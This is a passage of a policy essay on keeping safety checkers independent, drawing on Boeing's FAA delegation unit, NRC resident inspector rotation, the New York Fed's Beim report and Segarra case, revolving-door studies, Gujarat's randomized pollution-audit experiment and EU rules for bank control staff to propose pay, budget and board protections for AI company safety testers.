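Boeing reorganized its unit in 2021, separating the people who run it from the design engineers and business divisions. The next year it appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members who had concerns. The 2020 Act also required a panel of outside experts and FAA staff to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews.

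The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (February 2024) concluded that the reorganization had reduced but not removed the opportunities for retaliation, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". (A furlough ranking helps a company decide whom to send home first when work is short.) Some unit members said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that some employees told the panel they had not received an expected raise after they brought up safety concerns. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation.

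The reorganization changed little in practice for some engineers, who had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the previous structure. The company supervisor with authority over an engineer's pay and career took part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. In Boeing's wider safety reporting system, a manager could end up investigating a complaint from within their own department.

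The panel also criticized the FAA, whose staff described cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. Legal authority is less useful to a unit member if FAA managers may reverse the member's decisions. The panel also heard that FAA staff sometimes asked unit members for information on matters outside their delegated work, and it recommended that the agency stop pressing them for it. That recommendation conflicts somewhat with the House committee's wish for engineers who would tell the FAA about any safety worry. A unit member can't easily be both a trusted colleague and the regulator's informant, although a rule that lets the engineer choose when to speak is less intrusive than a standing demand for information.

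The panel relied mainly on interviews and did not publish the share of unit members who feared retaliation, so nobody can compare its findings with the 39 percent or 29 percent from 2016. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel also asked Boeing for data on whether the company's measures to protect the unit were working, but Boeing provided none.

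### Where matters stand in 2026

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. It was tracking each one as of September 2024, the date of the latest entry in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), but the entry doesn't give the number completed. Congress also added annual ethics training for unit members in 2024, according to the notes to *49 U.S.C. Chapter 447*.

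In 2025 the FAA renewed the authorization for Boeing's unit for three years. In September 2025 it proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the member had determined that the airplane did not meet the standards. The pressure apparently continued after the reforms, but this time the FAA found out and acted, though slowly.

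Later that month, the FAA let Boeing's unit resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new airplanes, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. Comparing the number of faults each group finds could provide the measurement that the panel lacked. If Boeing's staff are under pressure, they should find fewer faults than the inspectors.

### What carries over to AI companies

Unit members can do more than advise. Boeing needs findings that its airplane complies with the rules, and if a member refuses to make one, someone has to resolve the refusal. Safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have no such power over a release, and California's SB 53 doesn't give them any.

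This authority should make people more willing to object. The hypothetical tester in the earlier examples had a 5 percent chance of changing the decision and a threshold of $4.2 million for objecting. If the company needed the tester's signature, the chance might rise to 60 percent (also an invented figure), which would lower the threshold to $350,000. The chance would still be below 100 percent because managers might appeal to the regulator or find a more agreeable colleague to sign.

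The other big difference is that aviation has written standards. A unit member can cite a federal rule that a part fails, which makes a refusal look less like a personal opinion. AI companies write most of their own thresholds, can revise them, and often need judgment to decide whether a model has crossed one. But standards can also give people a reason to stay quiet. When Boeing found that MCAS violated no requirement, a concern that turned out to be important was dropped. An AI company that copied the aviation system before good standards existed would probably have this problem more often. Its safety staff would need a right to take serious concerns to an outside body even when no rule had been broken.

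Congress could give AI testers similar legal authority, but the testers would also need a regulator able to understand their findings. The FAA had certified aircraft for decades and still struggled to oversee 1,500 people with 23 engineers. No US agency has comparable experience approving AI models.

The findings about pay and management apply more directly to AI labs because they don't depend on anything specific to airplanes. Boeing's unit members had legal independence, a ban on interference and a separate reporting line, yet some still thought their raises depended on not causing trouble. An AI company could adopt all three protections and get the same result if a tester's former manager still influenced the tester's pay.

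## Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks: secondment, fixed terms and rotation

Boeing's certification engineers had legal authority, but Boeing still set their raises. Inspectors at US nuclear plants also work on site, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hires, pays and promotes them. Bank regulators have long placed examiners inside the largest banks in the same way. Both arrangements are close to secondment, and some AI companies have since used the bank examiners as a model for outside evaluators.

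Before 1978 the NRC's inspectors traveled to plants from regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time there, much of it reading records, according to *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, a 1983 report by GAO, the government's audit office. Resident inspectors now have an office at the plant, watch the work as it happens, check the company's account of any incident, and talk to an off-site supervisor several times a week. NRC's *Benchmarking*, a comparison with other agencies, counted 119 resident inspectors at 57 locations.

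Nuclear plants pay for their resident inspectors indirectly, because the law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget through fees. But no plant chooses its inspector or sets the inspector's pay.

### From three years to ten

Congress worried from the start that inspectors who saw the same people every day would lose their objectivity, so the NRC limited how long they could stay at one site, and it has changed that limit repeatedly. The last column below uses an assumed 18 months for an inspector to learn a plant, the midpoint of the one to two years that most inspectors reported to GAO.

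| Year | Limit at one site | Main reason | Share of a full posting spent learning the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Objectivity | 50% |
| 1981 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping inspectors | 30% |
| 1984 | None | Forced moves would cost experience | Varies |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look | 30% |
| 1998 | 7 years | Budget | 21% |
| 2025 | 10 years | Unfilled posts | 15% |

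GAO made the case against forced moves in 1983, when the NRC had a five-year limit but had been afraid to enforce it. Inspectors paid an average of about $7,700 of their own money per move, because government allowances did not cover the full expense. When the NRC first pushed regional inspectors to move to plants, 17 percent of its reactor inspectors left in a year, up from 3.5 percent the year before. Replacements needed 18 to 24 months of training. Some resident inspectors also told GAO that after a couple of years at a plant, they began to see patterns in faults that had looked isolated, and that these patterns pointed to deeper problems.

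GAO added that the NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem but had limited means of testing it. Canada had kept two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without moving them. Its regulator reported no suspected cases of lost objectivity, though a regulator that had lost its objectivity might report the same thing.

The NRC dropped its limit on resident inspectors' terms in 1984 and restored it four years later. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, told the commissioners that the five-year rule seemed to have helped keep inspectors objective, though he gave no figures for this. Suspending the rule for two years would save $1.75 million. In August 1998, the Commission raised the limit to seven years, citing "the realities of the budget situation" (Hoyle, 1998, *Staff Requirements*).

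The latest increase in the limit on inspectors' postings, from seven years to ten, was meant to fill vacancies. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, wrote that requiring inspectors to move every seven years made the posts hard to fill. The Commission agreed to ten years in September 2025. According to Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, it also opened the job to people with physical science backgrounds and let inspectors work from home for up to three years after a posting, so they wouldn't have to move immediately. It asked for a later study of how the changes affected recruitment and retention, but not of how they affected objectivity.

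The limit seems to have been only part of the staffing problem. In November 1997, under the five-year rule, the NRC's ordinary residents had been at their current sites for an average of 1.36 years and senior residents for 2.13. If everyone had stayed five years and arrivals were spread evenly, the average would have been 2.5. Many inspectors were evidently leaving long before they reached the limit. In fiscal year 1997, 22 percent of inspectors left the resident program, twice the rate of three years earlier, and more than half of them took other jobs inside the NRC.

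Agencies that don't limit how long residents can stay also have vacancies. The Department of Energy lets its site representatives stay for a whole career, and most do, but it has had to hire contractors to cover the work. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has residents at five weapons sites, abolished its limit in 2022 and has had to advertise posts repeatedly. None of the agencies the NRC surveyed was worried about objectivity.

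NRC staffing had improved somewhat by the time of the new limit. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reported that seven resident offices fell below 90 percent of full staffing in 2025, which was better than in previous years.

### Stock, houses and friends

The NRC bans many of its staff, along with their spouses and minor children, from owning shares in nuclear companies on a list it publishes each year (NRC, *Security Ownership Restrictions*). In one recent year, 11 employees reported owning banned shares, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). In the cases it had finished investigating, the inspector general found that the owners had not worked on matters involving those companies, and the NRC made them sell. By contrast, an AI safety tester with $10 million in their own company's stock would be working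 on matters involving that company.

Local ties are harder to ban, because inspectors and their families live near the plant. Under the NRC's *Conduct of Employees* (2025), an inspector may not rent a house from the power company but may rent one from a plant employee if the house is on the open market at a fair price. Inspectors should avoid company picnics, but they can join the coffee club, the credit union, a church or a scout group. They must consult their managers if they have a friend, spouse or child who works at the plant. They may inspect a neighbor's routine work, but should ask for guidance before making a critical evaluation of it.

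These rules mostly deal with appearances and favors, so an inspector can follow all of them and still come to think like the plant's engineers. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* sets out other measures meant to counter this. Residents spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. A supervisor watches each inspector at work at least once a year, where practicable, and records a judgment of the inspector's objectivity in the annual review. The NRC's definition of objectivity also rules out antagonism toward the company.

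Two of the rules could work against independence. Managers who visit a plant must ask its executives how the NRC is doing there, and supervisors should find out whether there have been serious conflicts over findings. Managers have to check that a complaint is valid, but an inspector still knows that the executives' opinions reach the person who writes the annual review. The NRC also forbids inspectors to track minor issues over time. This protects companies from inspectors who collect trivial findings, but the resident inspectors who spoke to GAO had found serious problems by noticing how minor ones were connected.

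In 2024 the NRC began allowing inspectors to serve another full posting at the same plant, even directly after the last one, but left the time limit in its objectivity rules unchanged. The inspector general looked into a complaint about an inspector who had served at one plant, dealt with its owner for several years as an NRC engineer, and then become resident inspector at the owner's neighboring plant. The inspector general found no breach of policy but called the guidance inconsistent.

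Companies can also put pressure on a regulator's managers instead of its inspectors. In August 2019 industry representatives met NRC managers and asked them to halt experiments on a type of electrical fire, and a manager ordered a halt the same day. The NRC later ran the tests under essentially the same procedures, and the inspector general put the cost of the duplicated work at about $377,000. The NRC managers didn't live beside a plant, and a time limit on site postings would not have applied to them.

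Critics of an inspection regime usually look for capture, but a regulator can also miss problems because it spends less time inspecting. In a paper for the commissioners, NRC staff estimated that a set of changes to the inspection program would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent. The Commission approved significant revisions in April 2026, while still assuming at least two residents at each plant, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

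### The Beim report and Carmen Segarra

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest US banks and failed to prevent the disaster that hit them in 2008. The next year its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and a former banker, to find out why. Beim could interview anyone, on condition that the results stayed secret. A commission investigating the financial crisis released them in 2011 among hundreds of other documents, and hardly anyone noticed.

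Beim's 27-page report blamed the New York Fed's culture, in which examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who watered down findings until everyone could agree on them. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* quotes the report's finding that examiners inside the banks relied on good relations with bankers and often believed "that a non-confrontational style will enhance that process". One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." ProPublica reported that senior officials asked Beim to remove that remark and he refused.

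If the supervisor was right, rotation was far too slow to fix the problem. The New York Fed typically moved examiners every few years for this reason, but each new examiner joined a team with established habits.

Beim recommended hiring outspoken experts, even at the risk of getting "disruptive personalities", and grading staff on their willingness to contradict the boss. In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, and stationed her at Goldman Sachs. The Fed dismissed her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio program This American Life published excerpts in September 2014.

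Some of the recordings concern a deal in which Goldman temporarily held shares belonging to the Spanish bank Banco Santander for a fee of about $40 million. The deal made Santander look better capitalized. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, privately called it "legal but shady" and wanted to make Goldman nervous about it. Segarra found a clause that seemed to require the Fed's agreement. A Goldman executive said the clause was only for Goldman's benefit, and the examiners moved on. Afterward, one examiner worried that hard questions might discourage Goldman from sharing information, although banks are legally required to give the Fed what it asks for.

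Segarra's dismissal followed a dispute over whether Goldman had a policy on conflicts of interest. She concluded that it did not. A week before she lost her job, her boss spent 40 minutes trying to get her to change that finding. She offered to submit it and be overruled, which would have left a record of the disagreement, but he kept pressing.

The New York Fed said it fired Segarra "entirely on performance grounds" and not for raising concerns. It rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had acted on Beim's recommendations. Some colleagues had complained that she was abrasive, but Beim had told the New York Fed to expect abrasiveness if it wanted honest staff. A judge dismissed her retaliation suit because the facts did not fit the law she had used, without deciding who was right. Segarra chose what to record and journalists chose what to broadcast, but the recording of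 the final argument is still better evidence than either side's later account. It shows a manager working hard to soften a finding before anyone senior had to read it.

Dudley and Beim testified at a Senate hearing that November, and the Federal Reserve Board in Washington announced a review of whether examiners' views were reaching its senior officials, ProPublica reported.

Goldman could not fire Segarra or cut her pay, so her chance of losing her job (q in the earlier inequality for a staff member who objects) depended on the regulator rather than the bank. Secondment helps only if the home organization is willing to consider the inspector's findings.

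### Two regulators for the same bank

Beim's evidence came from interviews. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found a way to measure leniency.

Many US banks have state charters, and both a state and a federal agency supervise them. To avoid duplicating work, the agencies often alternate examinations, 12 or 18 months apart. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank cannot pick the friendlier team for a bad year. Both agencies rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). Comparing their ratings of the same bank removes the effect of differences between banks.

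Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then reversed some of these downgrades by upgrading more often. Banks also reported worse loans and lower profits when the federal team was in charge.

Where state regulators were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid their government aid. This suggests the leniency was at least partly a mistake, although a tougher rating isn't always more accurate.

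The researchers found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks. The leniency seemed to arise because state agencies gave more weight to the local economy and some had fewer resources. Rotating examiners within a state agency would do little about either. The gap in leniency was between institutions, and it was visible only because two of them examined the same bank.

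### Audit partners

Company auditors have had compulsory rotation for decades. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting fraud at Enron, the partner who leads the audit of a US public company and the partner who reviews it must step down after five years. The earlier limit for lead partners was seven years. Under the regulator's rules, partners who step down must stay away from that client for another five years, but the audit firm can stay indefinitely.

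Studies of audit partner rotation have had mixed results. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Brian Litt, Divesh Sharma and colleagues, 2014) found that companies' accounts were worse in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two, which fits what nuclear inspectors said about learning a plant. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Henry Laurion, Alastair Lawrence and James Ryans, 2017) found no change in how often accounts contained errors, but more discoveries of past errors after a new partner arrived. The two findings can both be true, since a newcomer may spot problems a predecessor had got used to but miss others that take experience to see.

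Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021) used data from the body that inspects US auditors in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. They found no decline in audit quality the longer a partner stayed with a client, and little sign of a benefit from replacing the partner. They think audit firms work to prevent disruption around planned changes; unplanned changes were more disruptive. A regulator can get some of the same protection at a nuclear plant with two resident inspectors by never moving both at once.

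Sarbanes-Oxley also created a cooling-off period. An audit firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year. The evidence behind this rule was also mixed. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies with a former partner of their audit firm among their officers or directors. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no such problem among companies that hired finance executives from their auditor.

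A 2004 law bars senior bank examiners, for one year, from taking a job at a bank they have just supervised. A patient employer can wait out a year, but a longer ban would make the examiner's job less attractive to people with good prospects elsewhere.

### Do future jobs make checkers softer?

In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied credit rating analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings with those that other agencies gave the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers but not to the other companies they covered, so general leniency does not explain the inflation.

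In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found the same kind of favoritism at the US patent office, where examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Later patents cited these patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality. A ban on joining one particular firm would not stop an examiner from favoring other potential employers in the industry.

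Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seem to behave differently. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia et al., 2015) traced the careers of 336 of them across 284 accounting cases. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the SEC had been tougher on average, as measured by the damages they obtained and whether they pursued the chief executive. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hope of a private job made lawyers lenient. However, the study found signs of leniency in some groups, including lawyers based in Washington.

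A defense firm does not pay the fine when an SEC lawyer wins. It sees a skilled opponent whom it would like to have on its own side, and its clients need it more when enforcement is tough. A company with an inflated credit rating gains directly from the analyst's mistake. So being tough helps a checker's career if

b × G > a × L

Here b is the chance that the next employer sees and values the checker's tough work, and G is the resulting gain in the checker's future pay. Similarly, a is the chance that the next employer is one the checker has hurt, or a friend of it, and L is the resulting loss. As an example with invented numbers, suppose G and L are both $100,000. An SEC lawyer with b at 50 percent and a at 5 percent gains $45,000 on average by being tough. A credit analyst with b at 10 percent and a at 30 percent loses $20,000 on average.

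*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf 2020) found that analysts at the rating agency Moody's who left for investment banks had been more accurate than colleagues rating similar products. Banks could judge analysts' accuracy from later defaults.

Unfortunately, AI safety testers look more like the credit analysts. Few companies build the most capable models, which raises *a*, and much of a tester's best work is confidential, which lowers *b*. Publishing more test results under the testers' names would help, and would be less burdensome than a ban on changing jobs.

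### How long a checker should stay

The drawbacks of rotation are fairly well established. A newcomer to a nuclear plant needs one or two years to become fully useful, and some good people resign rather than move. The benefits are much less certain, because hardly anyone has measured how fast an inspector's judgment declines with familiarity. A simple calculation shows how much the benefits depend on that rate.

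Suppose an inspector catches 50 percent of serious problems during the 18 months it takes to learn the site, and 80 percent just after that. Familiarity then lowers the rate by a fixed number of percentage points each year. These figures are invented.

| Length of posting | Average caught, losing 1 point a year | Average caught, losing 3 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| 5 years | 69.8% | 67.3% |
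| 7 years | 71.4% | 67.1% |
| 10 years | 71.9% | 64.7% |

The best length, T, comes from

T² = L² + 2gL / d

where L is the learning time in years, g is the gain from learning (30 points here) and d is the yearly loss. It gives 9.6 years if familiarity costs one point a year and 5.7 years if it costs three. The NRC has therefore spent more than 40 years moving between limits that could each be right. Three years is a poor choice in both columns, but beyond that the differences are small, and a post left empty for six months could easily outweigh them. This makes the NRC's decision to go to ten years look defensible, if not proven.

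The calculation leaves out the kind of capture that Beim's supervisor saw, which came from the team and took three weeks. No length of posting would prevent that. A second institution that examines the same bank on its own schedule might help. Agarwal and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence here that an outside comparison finds something.

An AI company also changes faster than a reactor. A plant built in the 1980s still has much the same pipes, so an inspector in their tenth year there can still use what they learned in the first nine. Much of what a tester knows about one AI model may not apply to the next. If learning the site takes six months instead of 18, and an inspector loses three points a year to familiarity, the best posting length falls to about 3.2 years.

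## Who pays and appoints the checker: pollution auditors in Gujarat and control staff in banks

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, rotated its pollution auditors by barring any audit firm from inspecting the same factory more than three years in a row. The audits were still unreliable because each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In 2009, four economists and the state regulator stopped about half of the eligible factories in two cities from choosing or paying their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. Banks are a closer comparison to AI companies because their risk officers are employees, but the evidence on what protects those officers is weaker.

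### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to send the state's Pollution Control Board an audit report every year. The auditor had to visit the factory in three seasons, sample the waste water and chimney gas, and record the results.

The rules allowed the board to strike off an auditor who filed false reports and to close a factory that filed none. But a factory could replace an honest auditor with a more lenient one, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. Auditors and factory owners told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Factories that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost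 about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements. The board knew this and barely looked at the reports.

### The experiment

The study covered 473 factories in Ahmedabad and Surat over the audit years 2009 and 2010, some of which were randomly assigned to the new system.

| | Old system (240 factories) | New system (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
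| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, took the repeat measurements, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees.

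Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with the factories' actual pollution.

### False reports and actual pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

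The new system cut false reports by about 80 percent, which would leave roughly 5 percent of readings falsely within the limit. Some auditors still understated pollution. At factories under the new system, 39 percent of auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the repeat measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of them in the second year), and the same firm reported more violations at the factories that were not paying it, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. This should worry AI companies that rely on hiring conscientious people, because in Gujarat the same firm's honesty depended on the terms of the job.

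About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

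The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity over 70 percent of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10 percent of cases. An independent AI safety unit would likewise have little effect if the company's leaders could ignore its findings without consequence.

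### Which part of the package worked

The researchers introduced the changes together, and had too few factories to test each one separately. They also argue that each change depends on the others. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and carry on as before. With repeat measurements but no random assignment, factories could still look for a lenient auditor. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the work would still have a reason to skip it.

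The accuracy bonus began at the start of 2010, a year after the rest of the new system. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling during 2009, probably because factories were cleaning up, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. There was no similar jump under the old system. The bonus probably made auditors more honest, but this evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers didn't choose at random who got it. Auditors under the new system had already reported more pollution than those under the old one in 2009, so the other changes must have had a substantial effect without the bonus.

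Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They followed the system for only two years and warn that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

India has since adopted part of the design nationally. Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of environmental auditors, but leave the fee and payment method to later guidelines. One clause still refers to audits assigned by the "project proponent", the business under audit. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal critique from Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. The fee guidelines may matter as much as random assignment, because an assigned auditor who has to collect payment from the business still has a reason to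 please it.

### Pay and removal rules for bank control staff

European law lets banks hire and pay their own control staff (the employees in risk management, compliance and internal audit), but it limits how banks can use that power.

Under Article 92 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, in the part headed *Title VII Prudential Supervision*, control staff must earn their pay by meeting the objectives of their own jobs, "independent of the performance of the business areas they control". Someone who checks the mortgage desk can't have a bonus that grows with mortgage profits. The board's pay committee must directly oversee what senior risk and compliance officers earn. The UK has the same two rules, and the PRA Rulebook's *Control Functions* adds that pay must be high enough to attract qualified people. (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, supervises UK banks.)

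Article 92 doesn't mention shares in the bank, although a chief risk officer checks the whole bank and the bank's share price reflects the performance of every desk. The gap would be larger at an AI company whose value comes mainly from one family of models, because almost any tester with shares has a financial stake in the product they are testing.

The EU has also made control staff harder to remove. A later directive, in the final text published by the Council of the European Union, bars a bank from removing its head of risk, compliance or internal audit without prior approval from the board members who supervise the executives. Control staff must be able to report directly to those board members. At a large bank, the head of risk must be a separate senior manager with no other job. In July 2026, OpenAI put one vice president in charge of both research and safety, which would probably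 break an equivalent rule for AI labs. EU countries had to apply the new rules from January 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *CRD6* (2024).

The directive also requires "sufficient" resources for control staff but sets no figure. Its removal rule protects department heads but not their staff.

UK rules make individual managers answerable for the independence of control staff. A 2016 version of the PRA Rulebook's *Prescribed Responsibilities* lists duties for named senior managers at banks, including safeguarding the independence of the risk function and running the whistleblowing procedures, which cover the protection of staff who raise concerns. If a bank sidelines its risk officer, the regulator knows which manager to question. Outsiders don't know which manager at OpenAI was answerable for the dismissal of its three safety researchers.

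According to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), the British government and regulators want to halve the regulatory burden of the senior managers regime while keeping individual accountability, and they published the first changes in April 2026.

### Do powerful risk officers go with lower risk?

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) built an index of how much power 72 large US banking companies gave to risk management. Four parts of the index concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the company's five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two parts measured whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and how often the committee met.

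The measure of risk was the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days, typically 4.7 percent. When a company scored one standard deviation higher on the index, this fall was 5 to 13 percent smaller the following year, which would bring the typical fall down to roughly 4.1 to 4.4 percent. Companies with high scores before the 2008 crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

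A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, so the officer may not be the cause of the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this by comparing each bank with itself over time, and by using changes in risk management at other banks of similar size. The link between powerful risk officers and lower risk remained, but they think both explanations are probably partly true. Banks that did worst in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their controls more than others afterward, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk changes slowly.

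The evidence for high pay in particular is thin. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time and examined the parts of the index separately, neither the risk officer's relative pay nor the quality of board oversight had a significant link with risk. During the crisis, smaller share-price falls were linked mainly to better board oversight. The study also doesn't test the European rules, because a risk officer can be among the best-paid people at a bank and still have a bonus tied to its profits. Share-price falls also measure harm to shareholders rather than to the public.

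### A budget and a board committee for an AI safety unit

An AI company could copy part of the Gujarat system by having a committee of non-executive directors take the place of the central pool. The committee would appoint the safety unit's head and set the pay scale for its staff. Nobody could remove the head, close the unit or change whom it reports to without the committee's approval. The head would hire and dismiss the unit's staff, so that executives who couldn't remove the head couldn't dismiss a tester instead.

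Staff would receive cash or a market-tracking fund instead of company shares. If the hypothetical tester had no company shares to lose and the chance of dismissal dropped from 10 percent to 2 percent, the tester's threshold for objecting would fall from $4.2 million to $240,000.

The committee would also control a ring-fenced budget. Suppose a hypothetical company each year spends $10 billion on computing power and releases four major models.

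| Item | How the committee sets it | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for safety tests | 2 percent of the company's total | $200 million |
| Repeat tests by a separate team | One test in five | $40 million |
| Pay for 100 staff | $1 million each | $100 million |
| Bonuses for accuracy | 10 percent of pay | $10 million |
| Total | | $350 million |

The computing budget needs to be a share of current capacity. If the company doubled its computing power, a 2 percent share would grow from $200 million to $400 million, while a fixed $200 million would shrink to 1 percent of the total. OpenAI's 20 percent promise to its Superalignment team had the same weakness as a fixed budget.

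Even a fixed share of the company's computing power can fail to keep up with the number of releases. If the company starts releasing 12 models a year without buying more chips, the unit's computing power per release drops from $50 million to about $17 million, even though its total budget is unchanged. The committee could prevent this by setting a minimum of, say, $40 million per release, which would raise the computing budget to $480 million. It should also check delivery every quarter and count only current hardware, so that the company can't meet its obligation by supplying old chips or waiting until December.

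Ring-fencing chips would sometimes leave them idle while product teams needed them. The unit could lend them out and take them back at short notice. It would have to make both decisions itself, because a product team close to a launch will always have a good reason to keep borrowed chips a little longer.

### Paying for accuracy without paying for alarms

Paying testers a bonus for each danger they found would reward false alarms, and executives would soon stop listening to their warnings. Gujarat's bonus avoided this by rewarding auditors for readings that matched the repeat measurements.

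An AI company could do the same for tests that a second team can repeat. For other questions it could score forecasts. Before a release, a tester might state the chance that outsiders will defeat a certain safeguard within 90 days. Call the stated chance r, and let x be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The bonus is

B × (1 − (r − x)²)

where B is the largest possible bonus. If the tester really believes that the chance is s, stating r instead costs them B × (r − s)² on average, so honesty pays best. With B at $100,000, a tester who believes the chance is 10 percent loses $16,000 on average by exaggerating it to 50 percent, and $1,000 by calling it zero.

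The formula is much less useful for rare disasters. If the tester believes a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance, reporting zero costs the tester only $10 on average. And if the company heeds a warning, nobody can score it, because the company never releases the version of the safeguard that the warning was about. Paying for accuracy therefore suits questions that come up often and have measurable answers. For judgments about catastrophe, flat pay is probably safer, as it was for Tirole's engineer when nobody else could secretly reward him.

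Matching also has the drawback that two AI safety teams with the same training could make the same mistake and both collect a bonus. The second team should therefore have a different employer and, if possible, different methods. The drawback was less serious in Gujarat, where the auditors measured things like the amount of soot in a chimney.

### When the board is captured too

A board committee protects a safety unit only if its members are willing to disagree with the chief executive. Ellul and Yerramilli found weaker risk management at banks with long-serving chief executives, and stronger risk management where more directors were independent. The link with independent directors disappeared when they compared each bank with itself over time. Still, a rule that relies on the board may work worst where the chief executive is most powerful, which is where the safety unit most needs protection.

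Directors who own shares also lose money when a release is delayed. Anthropic's trustees, who elect most of its board, could insist that the committee's members own no shares. The committee could publish the unit's budget and give written reasons for any removal. It could also be required to get an outside regulator's consent, much as a UK bank needs approval for its choice of chief risk officer, but no US agency has that role for AI.

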